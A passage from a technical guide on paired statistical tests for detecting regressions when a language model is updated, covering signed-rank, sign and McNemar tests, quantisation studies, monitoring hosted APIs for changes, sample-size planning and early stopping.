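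The third update is the main concern in practice, since updates to a language model often break a few inputs and leave the rest alone. The signed-rank test misses this damage because the five highest ranks are hardly higher than the ones just below them. The tests of the average detect it because they count all 60 points of each fall. When the tester asked whether the fall was smaller than 2 points, the signed-rank test wrongly indicated that it was. The tests of the average avoid this error. The t-test, for example, gives a p-value of 0.78, because the measured fall already exceeds the 2-point margin.

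Scores with a fixed range, such as pass rates or grades from 0 to 100, limit how much one input can distort the average, so the sign-flip test suits them if the claim is about average performance. Token counts, costs and response times have no upper limit, so a single 30,000-token answer can dominate the average, and the signed-rank test is safer for these measures.

### One pass-or-fail run per input

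With a single pass-or-fail run per input, the sign test, the signed-rank test and the sign-flip test give the same p-value, because all the nonzero differences have the same size and share one rank. In an earlier example, an update turned eight passes into failures and four failures into passes. Each of the twelve differences has rank 6.5, so the positive rank sum is 4 × 6.5 = 26 and the negative one is 8 × 6.5 = 52. All three tests give a p-value of 0.39. Pratt's treatment of zeros changes the shared rank but not the p-value.

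Statisticians know this test on pass-or-fail pairs as the exact McNemar test. Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that when two percentages come from the same people, only those whose result changed carry information about the difference. If b inputs went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass, his original statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which the tester compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of the square of a standard normal value). For the counts 8 and 4 it is 16/12, or 1.33, with a p-value of 0.25. That is a poor approximation to the exact 0.39, which comes directly from the binomial distribution.

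Software can use the normal approximation without the user noticing. Suppose 500 inputs produce 14 changes from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass. SciPy's signed-rank function uses the approximation for tied data of this size and returns 0.074, while the exact value is 0.115. For single pass-or-fail runs, a binomial test on the two counts is better.

### How efficient the tests are in large samples

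Statisticians compare tests by the number of observations they need. *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"* (Hallin, Swan and Verdebout, 2013) defines the asymptotic relative efficiency of one test against another as the limit of m/n as n grows, where the first test uses n observations and the second needs m to match its power against small changes. An efficiency of 0.5 means that the first test needs twice as many observations as the second.

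The usual figures for normal differences take a few lines to derive. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1 and an update shifts them all by a small amount θ.

- The t-test uses the average, which moves by θ and has a standard error of 1/√n. The ratio of signal to noise is θ√n.
- The sign test uses the share of positive differences. That share rises from ½ to about ½ + θ/√(2π), with a standard error of 1/(2√n), so the ratio is θ√n × √(2/π).
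- The signed-rank test in effect uses the share of pairs of inputs whose two differences add up to more than zero. That share rises to about ½ + θ/√π, with a standard error of 1/√(3n), so the ratio is θ√n × √(3/π).

Each ratio grows with √n, so squaring the extra factors gives efficiencies against the t-test of 2/π (0.64) for the sign test and 3/π (0.955) for the signed-rank test. The sign-flip test has an efficiency of 1. Vovk and Wang say that the signed-rank test wastes about one observation in 22 and the sign test every third one. They derive these efficiencies, which match the classical results, for e-values, an alternative to p-values.

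For other symmetric distributions of the differences, the efficiency of the signed-rank test relative to the t-test is 12σ²(∫f²)², where f is the density and σ the standard deviation. For the sign test it is 4σ²f(0)², where f(0) is the density at the centre.

| Distribution of the differences | Signed-rank against t | Sign against t |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (flat, no tails) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Parabola-shaped | 0.864 | 0.45 |
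| Normal | 0.955 | 0.64 |
| Double-exponential (sharp peak, long tails) | 1.5 | 2 |

Patrick Breheny's course notes list the same values of 1, 0.96 and 1.5 for the unpaired rank test. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the parabolic distribution is the worst case for the rank test, so in large samples it needs at most about 16% more observations to match the t-test. Their result surprised statisticians at the time, many of whom considered rank tests convenient but wasteful. Hallin and colleagues note that the rank test's advantage over the t-test has no upper limit.

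Another variant replaces each rank with the corresponding value from a normal distribution. In large samples, it is at least as efficient as the t-test, and equally efficient only when the data are normal. But when the data have extremely long tails, it can need up to 1.91 times as many observations as the signed-rank test.

These figures hold in the limit as the number of inputs grows and the change shrinks, so they can be far off for a test on ten or twenty inputs. One reason is that the sign test on ten inputs can produce only a few p-values. At a level of 0.05, it rejects when nine or ten inputs change in the same direction, which happens by chance only 2.1% of the time. That is less than half the false-alarm rate the level allows, and the test loses power as a result. The signed-rank test on ten inputs has a false-alarm rate of 4.9%.

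The comparison between the tests also doesn't hold for large changes. If the scores on ten inputs all fall by about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1, the t-test gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁰. The other three tests cannot go below 0.002, so they cannot reach significance if correcting for many tests lowers the threshold below that. The t-test's small p-value depends on the differences following a normal distribution far into its tails, which ten observations cannot confirm.

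The formulas also assume that the update shifts every input by the same amount. Differences between two language models often have a sharp peak near zero and long tails, similar to the double-exponential row, which seems to favour rank tests. But the ranking of the tests reverses if the tails come from inputs that the update broke, as with the five broken inputs. The efficiency table therefore gives good reason to expect only small losses from the signed-rank test on well-behaved data, but only weak reason to expect gains on data from language models.

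### Quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. It usually changes many answers slightly, so it is a good way to try out paired tests. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran quantised versions of three language models on six sets of questions, 25,282 in all (20,282 for the largest model). They applied the exact McNemar test to single runs at temperature 0, and made it one-sided because they were looking only for losses.

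They compared it with two rules of thumb from earlier work. Under the first, a model counts as degraded if its accuracy drops by more than 2 points, and under the second, if at least 5% of the verdicts flip. The table shows five of the quantised versions.

| Model and change | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Verdicts flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
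| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit working memory | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | 0.61 | 0.000013 |

The share of verdicts that flipped differs by only a third of a percentage point between the first two rows. In the first row, 199 more verdicts flipped to failure than to success. In the second, the flips split almost evenly and accuracy rose slightly. The flip rule would reject both models, while the accuracy rule would accept all five, including the one with 4-bit weights, whose p-value is too small to attribute the change to chance. Neither rule would reject the 70B model.

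The 70B model with 4-bit weights, which the table omits, lost 39 points. The drop is obvious without a test, but its size led Kübler and colleagues to suspect a bug in the serving software. They spot-checked the same weights in another library and found a much smaller drop. A test can show that the measured system got worse, but that system includes the software around the model.

Flips can support a valid test of their own if the tester has a rerun of the old version, because the rerun shows how often an unchanged model flips and the three-batch comparison described earlier accounts for that rate. Kübler and colleagues argue that flips cannot support such a test because a tester would not know what rate to expect, but this applies to a fixed threshold such as 5%, not to a measured rate. Whether a balanced flip rate of 8.7% matters depends on the product, since it would not lower a leaderboard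 score but would harm a customer whose working prompt stopped working.

Kübler and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with reference answers, for the comparison described earlier between full scores and scores reduced to pass or fail. The table adds their third analysis, a win/loss test (the sign test), which counts only which model scored higher on each question.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score | Sign-flip test | Thresholded | Win/loss |
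|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.22% | | | |
| 8-bit weights | 58.21% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |
| 4-bit weights | 55.26% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

With 8-bit weights, the win/loss count does almost as well as the raw scores, so the small decline was spread over many questions. With 4-bit weights, the average fell four times as far, yet the sign test gives a larger p-value than before. The damage must come mostly from large losses on some questions, because the sign test ignores the size of a loss. The value of 0.00001 is again the smallest that 100,000 random sign flips can give, since the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of flips and k is the number at least as extreme as the data.

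In a synthetic check with continuous scores and a small real decline, the win/loss version gave a p-value of 0.073 and the sign-flip test gave 0.007. On pass-or-fail data, the two p-values agreed to within 0.001. Kübler and colleagues recommend the sign-flip test for all scores that are not pass or fail. They did not try the signed-rank test, which uses more information than the win/loss count and less than the raw scores. They also describe ways to combine results across sets of questions, which matter when a tester runs several tests at once.

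### Comparing whole outputs

Every test so far reduces a run to one score. An update can change the wording, the tone or the choice between two wrong answers without changing that score. Testing more scores detects some of these changes but produces more false alarms. Another approach compares the outputs directly, with the null hypothesis that any given output has the same probability under both versions.

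Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that sell access to open models really serve the published weights. Their test collects several outputs per prompt from each source and measures how similar any two outputs are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

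If the two sources are the same, an old output resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the statistic is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the outputs between the batches many times and recalculates the statistic each time. Only outputs for the same prompt count as similar, so the comparison remains paired by input. The shuffling relies on the same exchangeability assumption as the signed-rank test.

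With 25 prompts, ten outputs per prompt and at most 50 tokens per output, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks a text as machine-written.) In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) as different from Meta's published Llama weights. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of the published weights than a completely different language model's would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

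Gao and colleagues found the test weak against the mildest change they tried, using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It was also weak when they compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary when two models split text differently. In that setting it detected 8-bit quantisation of one Llama model only 7% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The similarity measure also compares each position separately, so it misses changes that only affect which words occur together. For example, if the old version answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" with equal probability, and the new one does the same with "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe", every position has the same mixture of words as before and the test can't detect the change.

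### Watching a hosted model for changes

Repeating such an audit every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly checks with Model Equality Testing would cost $146 a year for one API endpoint (an interface through which programs use a hosted model) at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $0.14 for the paper's own method. That method sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These log-probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages each token's value over the ten requests in a batch. It then takes the mean absolute difference between the two batches' averages and shuffles the requests between the batches to get a p-value.

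The methods were tested on 290 altered copies of five small open models and scored on how well they separated altered from unaltered copies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 and Model Equality Testing 0.67. A third method, comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions, scored 0.88 but would cost $332 a year. Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment of the weights after one training example. A probability carries far more information than a sampled token, and fine-tuning shifts nearly all of a model's probabilities a little.

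Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter return log-probabilities. On 189 endpoints that did, they ran hourly checks for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged these changes using a threshold rule instead of the test's p-values. The rule required the statistic to exceed both a fixed value and its recent average by 12 standard deviations. No provider confirmed a specific change. Checking a single output token also cannot reveal a change that affects only later text, such as a setting that makes answers shorter, and a provider that recognised the test prompt could treat it differently.

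*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for log-probabilities by using border inputs, prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, tiny numerical variations decide the tie, so an unchanged model's answers vary, while even a slight change to the model tends to make it give the same answer every time. This sensitivity makes temperature 0 useful for detecting change, though misleading for measuring behaviour. To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

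The simplest border-input test raises an alarm when a token appears in one batch of samples but not the other. With a single border input whose two answers are equally likely, three new samples all agree with probability 2 × (½)³, so the test would raise a false alarm 25% of the time. Ten new samples would reduce this to 0.2%. The practical version used 50 reference samples and three new samples for each of five border inputs, and averaged how far the shares of the answers had moved. It separated altered from unaltered models with a score of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

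They found border inputs on 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. According to the provider's changelog, one happened because Together AI redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method fails where a provider hides a reasoning model's first tokens, and it works best at temperature 0, which some providers no longer let users set.

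Both methods show only that something changed, which could be a new graphics processor or a new model. They suit a tester who needs continuous monitoring that uses few resources. If they detect a change, a paired test on real inputs with a well-chosen score can show whether it matters.

### Testing for a change in meaning

Token comparisons also react to harmless rewording. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare meanings instead. They turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For one input, they measure how much the set of similarities among old outputs differs from the set of similarities between old and new outputs. They get the p-value by shuffling the outputs rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an output are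 not independent.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. None of four medical roles changed GPT-4's answers significantly, but "comedian" did. "Child" did not, although its measured effect was larger than some that were significant for other models. When they compared other models' answers with GPT-4's, only two differed significantly. The rest are unlikely to really answer like GPT-4, so a lack of power is a likelier explanation. Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result means only that the embedding showed no detectable shift, not that the outputs have the same distribution. The p-values also change with the embedding model, so the tester should choose one in advance and use it throughout.

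The following table matches the data and the question to a test.

| Data | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail run per input | Did verdicts flip more in one direction? | Sign test (exact McNemar) |
| Only "better" or "worse" for each input | Did most inputs move the same way? | Sign test |
| Per-input means, equal numbers of runs | Did scores shift in one direction on these inputs? | Signed-rank test |
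| Token counts, costs or times with extreme values | Did they generally rise or fall? | Signed-rank test |
| Per-input means | Did the average change? | Sign-flip test, or t-test with many inputs |
| Many full outputs per prompt | Did the outputs change in any way? | Model Equality Testing |
| Many full outputs for one prompt | Did the meaning change? | Sign-free shuffling test on embeddings |
| First-token log-probabilities | Has a hosted model changed since the last check? | Log-probability tracking |
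| First tokens at temperature 0 | Has a hosted model changed since the last check? | Border inputs |

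## How many inputs and how many runs are needed

The power of any of these tests depends on the number of inputs and on how many times each version runs on them. The variance of the average difference shows how to balance the two.

### The variance of the average difference

The measured difference on one input is the true change on that input plus noise from the runs. Let v_old be the variance between runs of the old version on one input, averaged over the inputs, and v_new the same for the new version. Averaging r runs divides the variance by r, and subtracting the two means adds their variances, so the noise in one difference has variance (v_old + v_new)/r.

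The true change varies too, because an update can help on some inputs and hurt on others. Let S be its variance across the population of inputs. The noise is unrelated to the true change, so the variances add, and averaging over n independent inputs divides the total by n:

Var(average difference) = (S + (v_old + v_new)/r) / n.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a slightly more general form of this formula for language models, in which the two versions can run different numbers of times.

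Suppose scores are pass-or-fail with pass rates near 50%, so v is about 0.25 for each version, the largest value it can have. Suppose also that the true change has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across inputs, so S = 0.04. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 runs per version among inputs.

| Inputs | Runs per input | S + 0.5/r | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
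| 200 | 5 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

With 50 runs per input, the tester would need 93 inputs, or 4,650 runs per version, to match the precision of 1,000 inputs run once. If inputs are free, running as many as possible once each is the most precise design. With only five inputs, the signed-rank test's two-sided p-value can't go below 0.0625, however many runs there are.

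With only one run per input, though, the tester can't separate S from the noise or draw conclusions about a particular input.

### When only these inputs matter

S is in the formula because the tested inputs are a sample, and another sample would have had a different average change. If the tester cares only about these inputs, such as the 20 workflows that a company's customers use, S drops out. The variance is then (v_old + v_new)/(nr), which depends only on the total number of runs, and all four rows of the table would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

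The usual paired tests do not provide this gain by themselves. The t-test's standard error comes from the spread of the differences, which includes S. With 20 inputs, 50 runs each and an average fall of 5 points, the fall is one standard error from zero in the t-test, but 2.2 standard errors from zero if the standard error includes only the noise between runs. To get the gain, the tester can shuffle the runs between the versions within each input, as with unequal run counts, and use the average difference as the statistic.

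Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this narrower question is rarely the right one for a benchmark, since people read a benchmark score as a sign of general ability. Wang's exceptions are tests with a published list of questions, such as a driving theory exam, and specific open problems that someone wants solved. I think checking an update against a fixed list of important tasks is another exception.

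### How much of the variance is noise

Whether extra runs are worthwhile depends on the size of S relative to v_old + v_new. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of correctness, and the noise between runs was typically larger than S. On 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem, the standard error due to the choice of problems was usually less than half the standard error due to the runs.

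The gap was wider for two models trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights). On 500 software-repair tasks, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the runs did. Averaging 36 answers per task would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter. An update to an existing model is closer to this case than to a comparison of two unrelated models.

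Temperature also affects where the variation comes from. On a test of code understanding, most of it came from noise between runs when the temperature was 0.8 and from differences between questions when it was 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb for single runs, the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. At 50% that is 0.25, less than half of the 0.54 in the table above. Real pass rates cluster near 0% and 100%, where runs vary less, so the example is pessimistic for a typical test set.

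Indeed measured the share of the single-run variance that comes from S, which is S/(S + v_old + v_new), for five small models answering with and without step-by-step reasoning. The share ranged from about 0 to 0.89. It was 0.89 for Gemma 3 on mathematics, where five runs per question narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%. For Qwen 3 on the same questions it was 0.02, and five runs narrowed the interval by more than half. Step-by-step reasoning changed Gemma's accuracy by 42 points, and the size of the change varied widely between questions. Extra runs cannot average out that variation. The example with S = 0.04 has a share of 0.07.

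*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports less benefit from reruns, based on 16 models run five times on 99 programming problems at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by at most 14%, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Reruns should help more when estimating a difference in scores than they do for these single-model scores, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty between problems.

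A pilot can answer the question for a particular model and set of inputs. The tester runs both versions several times on some of the inputs and estimates v on each input from the spread of its runs, dividing by r − 1 rather than r. The tester then estimates S by subtracting (v_old + v_new)/r from the variance of the measured differences. If the differences have a variance of 0.13 with five runs per version on each input, and v averages 0.2 for each version, the estimate is 0.13 − 0.4/5 = 0.05. The estimate can be negative when S is small, in which case zero is the sensible value.

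### Dividing a budget

New inputs often cost money, because someone has to write them and check the answers. Suppose a new input costs c and one run of both versions on it costs g. The total cost is n(c + rg), and the variance for a fixed budget is smallest when

r = √( (v_old + v_new)/S × c/g ).

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for a single model's score. In the example with S = 0.04, the formula gives 3.5√(c/g) runs per input. Three or four runs per input are best if an input costs as much as one run of both versions, and about 11 are best if it costs ten times as much.

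Using slightly more or fewer runs per input than the optimum hardly matters. When c equals g, the standard error for the same money is 10% larger with ten runs per input than with four, and 14% larger with a single run. Three to five runs are a reasonable starting point when the costs are unclear, and Indeed also recommends this. When inputs are scarce, as with a competition that has only 30 problems, the tester can only add runs, and should do so until (v_old + v_new)/r is small compared with S.

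### The sample size for a given change

To reject at the 0.05 level, a two-sided test needs a measured change of at least 1.96 standard errors. To get there 80% of the time, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.80 in total. Setting a change of δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (S + (v_old + v_new)/r) / δ².

For a 5-point change in the running pass-or-fail example, δ is 0.05 and the t-test needs the following numbers.

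| Runs per input | Inputs needed | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,695 | 1,695 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 283 | 2,830 |
| 50 | 157 | 7,850 |

Even with unlimited runs, the tester would need 126 inputs. Halving the change to 2.5 points multiplies every number by four.

Miller works through an example with no noise between runs and a 3-point change, gets 969 questions, and advises that new test sets should have at least 1,000. The example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes S equal to 1/12, but the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9. The corrected answer is 727 questions.

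The signed-rank test needs slightly more inputs than the t-test if the differences are roughly normal. Dividing 283 by its efficiency of 0.955 gives 296. Gottfried Noether published a more direct formula in 1987:

n = 7.85 / (3(P − ½)²),

where P is again the probability that the differences on two randomly chosen inputs add up to more than zero, and the 3 comes from its standard error of 1/√(3n). For normal differences, P = Φ(√2 × δ/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. With ten runs, σ is √0.09 = 0.3, so P is 0.593 and n is about 301.

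Noether's formula works for small changes but overestimates the number of observations needed for large ones. Shieh, Jan and Randles (2007), in *Power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, checked it against 10,000 simulated data sets per setting. For normal data and a one-sided test at 80% power, the formula gives 167 observations for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and a more exact method gives 164. For a shift of one standard deviation, they give 12 and 9. With 9 observations at that larger shift, Noether's formula predicts a power of 71%, but the simulated power was 85%.

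The reason is that Noether's formula uses the variance of the rank sum when nothing has changed, while the exact method recalculates it for the change in question. The shape of the data matters more than this refinement. For the same shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the exact method requires only 109 observations if the data follow the double-exponential distribution.

### Estimating P from a pilot

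The positive rank sum equals the number of positive Walsh averages, including averages of a difference with itself. To estimate P, the tester removes these self-averages by subtracting the number of positive differences, then divides by the number of distinct pairs, n(n − 1)/2. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Formulae for power analyses for one-sample t and sign tests* gives worked examples.

In the running example of ten graded inputs, the positive rank sum is 7 and two differences are positive, so P is (7 − 2)/45 = 0.11. Noether's formula then gives 17.3, which rounds up to 18 inputs. The test on ten inputs gave a p-value of 0.037, but a tester who expected the same decline again would need nearly twice as many inputs to detect it reliably.

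A pilot of ten inputs is a weak basis for planning, however. The confidence interval for the decline ran from half a point to 8 points. If the true decline were 2 points with the same spread, the t-test formula would give about 52 inputs. Pilots that look interesting also tend to overstate the change, because those that understate it are less likely to look interesting. It is safer to take the spread from the pilot and set δ to the smallest change that would matter.

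The sample size estimated from a small pilot also depends on the method. For one set of ten differences, the CBU page gives a sample size of 26 using Noether's formula and 15 using a method based on a standardised effect size.

### Simulating power from pilot runs

Simulation avoids the formulas and handles ties, zeros and odd distributions. The tester draws n inputs at random from the pilot, with replacement. For each input, the tester draws two sets of r runs, also with replacement, from the old version's pilot runs on that input. The first set stands in for the old version and the second for the new one. The tester then adds an artificial change to the second set, for example by turning one pass in ten into a failure, and runs the signed-rank test on the simulated differences. After 10,000 repeats of the whole procedure, the power is the share of p-values that are 0.05 or less. The tester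 can check the code by leaving out the artificial change, which should give a share of about 5% or a little less.

Pilots with few runs make the simulated noise too small. An input that passed three times out of three will always pass in the simulation, although its true pass rate may be 80%. On average, resampling from three runs understates the variance between runs by a third, and resampling from ten by a tenth.

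The artificial change should resemble the damage the tester fears. The next table compares two ways an average fall of 5 points could come about, with 300 inputs and ten runs per input. The values are normal approximations.

| How the average falls by 5 points | Signed-rank test | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Every input falls from a 50% pass rate to 45% | 96% | 97% |
| 5% of inputs go from always passing to always failing, the rest stay at 50% | about 35% | about 80% |

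A sample-size formula that uses only the average change would not reveal this difference. A tester who is worried about a few broken inputs should either plan for a test of the average or expect to need several times as many inputs for the signed-rank test.

### Power and the flip rate

With one pass-or-fail run per input, the sample-size formula becomes simpler. The variance of a difference is then almost exactly the flip rate f, the share of inputs whose verdict changed, as in the earlier example with a flip rate of 10% and a variance of 0.1. Kübler and colleagues derive the power of their one-sided test as

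1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(n/f)).

Power therefore depends on both the drop in accuracy and the flip rate. The table applies the formula to the 25,282 questions in their experiments.

| Drop in accuracy | 4% of verdicts flip | 9% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 77% | 48% | 28% |
| 0.5 points | 99% | 84% | 55% |
| 0.8 points | over 99% | over 99% | 88% |

For a fixed drop, more flips make detection harder, because the extra flips go equally in both directions and add noise to the average without moving it. Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of inputs needed to detect a 0.2-point drop with 95% probability therefore depends on the flip rate. It is about 135,000 at a flip rate of 5% and about 271,000 at 10%, so a test set of ordinary size is too small to certify a model to that precision.

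### Leaving out inputs that never flip

If a tester knew in advance which inputs would not flip, leaving them out would save money without reducing power, because δ√(n/f) would stay the same.

Kübler and colleagues tried to predict which verdicts would flip under compression. They ran the original Llama 3.1 model ten times at temperature 0.3 on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and removed the 5,604 on which the verdict never changed. They then checked how many of the flips caused by two kinds of compression were among the remaining questions.

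| Change to the model | Flips, all questions | Flips, reduced set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| 8-bit working memory | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

Removing 5,604 questions from 12,032 leaves 6,428, but the paper reports 6,807 in the reduced set and calculates its flip rates from that number. Whichever count is right, the shares of flips kept are the same and the reduced set has a little over half of the questions.

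My main worry about this method is the lost flips. The 5,604 questions include those that the original model always got right, and users notice new failures on such questions. An update that breaks a few previously reliable inputs could pass a test that omits them. Trimming suits repeated checks of mild changes such as compression, where flips mostly come from answers that were already borderline. For other updates, the tester should keep at least a random sample of the reliable inputs.

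The tester also needs fresh runs of the old version after trimming, because the pilot results for the remaining inputs are biased. For example, an input with a true pass rate of 95% has a 60% chance of passing all ten pilot runs and being removed. If it stays in, it has failed at least once, and its pilot pass rate averages 87.5%. A new batch from the unchanged model would average 95%, which looks like an improvement of 7.5 points. Inputs with low pass rates have the opposite bias, but the two biases cancel only if the test set happens to be balanced.

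### Stopping early

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether agents have got worse, puts the cost of a complex run at $5 to $15, so checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Testing after each batch and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 can save money, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced tests, an unchanged model would be flagged as changed about 14% of the time.

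One remedy is to plan a small number of looks at the results and use a stricter threshold at each, as clinical trials have done since the 1970s. With two looks, halfway and at the end, a threshold of 0.029 at both keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 0.05, but the maximum sample is about 11% larger. In the earlier example, the tester would plan for 314 inputs instead of 283 and look after 157. If the 5-point change is real, the test stops at the first look 46% of the time and uses 241 inputs on average. If nothing has changed, it nearly always uses all 314.

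Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester reach a decision after any run. Bhardwaj uses it to test whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The tester starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each pass and by 0.2/0.1 after each failure, and stops when the product leaves a fixed range. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the range runs from 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 to 0.90/0.05 = 18. The tester declares a decline at the upper limit, which five failures in a row are enough to reach, and declares that the agent still passes 90% of the time at the lower limit, which takes 20 passes in a row.

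Bhardwaj states that this takes about 52 runs on average if the agent is sound and 34 if it has declined, compared with 109 for a fixed sample. The formulas in the same paper give about 54 in both cases, and a standard fixed-sample test needs about 101, so the reduction is close to half in both cases. In Bhardwaj's experiments the test used 78% fewer runs. A reduction that large is plausible for agents that almost never fail, since 20 straight passes end the test.

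Bhardwaj uses Wald's test to compare one pass rate with a threshold, not to compare paired results from two versions. The same arithmetic works for paired pass-or-fail results if the tester looks only at flips. If nothing has changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the decline that matters would make 70% of flips go from pass to fail. The tester starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for each flip from pass to fail and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for each flip from fail to pass. With a one-sided level of 0.05 and 80% power, the tester stops and reports a decline if the product reaches 16, or stops and reports no such decline if it falls to 0.21. This takes about 15 flips on average if nothing has changed and about 23 if the decline is real, compared with 37 for a fixed sample. At a flip rate of 10%, 23 flips require about 230 inputs.

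If the tester drops the lower limit and raises the upper one to 1/0.05 = 20, they can check after every input, stop at any time, or add more inputs later. This is valid because, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the running number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes the running number as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

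In the running example, eight falls and two rises give 1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.3, well below 20, so the tester would test more inputs. This calculation does not use the sizes of the differences. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes versions based on the signed-rank statistic, which also use the ranks.

A test that allows stopping at any time has less power than a fixed-size test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models adjacent on a leaderboard. The anytime-valid test left five of nine pairs undecided, and the fixed-size test left four on the same data. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the savings from stopping early depend on the size of the change, and the hardest comparisons to settle save the least. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the stopping point also depends on the results, so a repeat of the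 same evaluation may end after a different number of samples.

Another way to save runs is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling the items whose scores are still uncertain and stops on the others. In nine validation settings based on a plan of 200 items with ten runs each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions. It is more cautious about stopping when the success rate is close to zero, because a few rare successes can then greatly change the estimate.

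That tool measures one model's score. To adapt the idea to a paired comparison, a tester has to run both versions the same number of times on each input, since unequal counts can cause false alarms in the signed-rank test. The number of runs may differ between inputs, as long as swapping the labels "old" and "new" would not change the stopping rule's decision. The inputs should also be tested in random order, because if the easy ones come first, a test that stops early will cover only those.

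## Finding which inputs changed when many are tested

A signed-rank test can show that an update made a model worse, but it does not identify which inputs changed. In the running example, the p-value of 0.037 is evidence that the ten scores as a group moved down. Input 8 lost the most points, but deciding whether the model's behaviour on it changed requires a separate test on input 8's own runs.

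Suppose a tester runs each version ten times on each of 200 inputs, marks each run pass or fail, and tests each input for a change at the 0.05 level. If the update changed nothing, the tester should expect up to 10 false alarms. If each test had the full 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be more than 99.99%.

### Bonferroni's correction and the smallest attainable p-value

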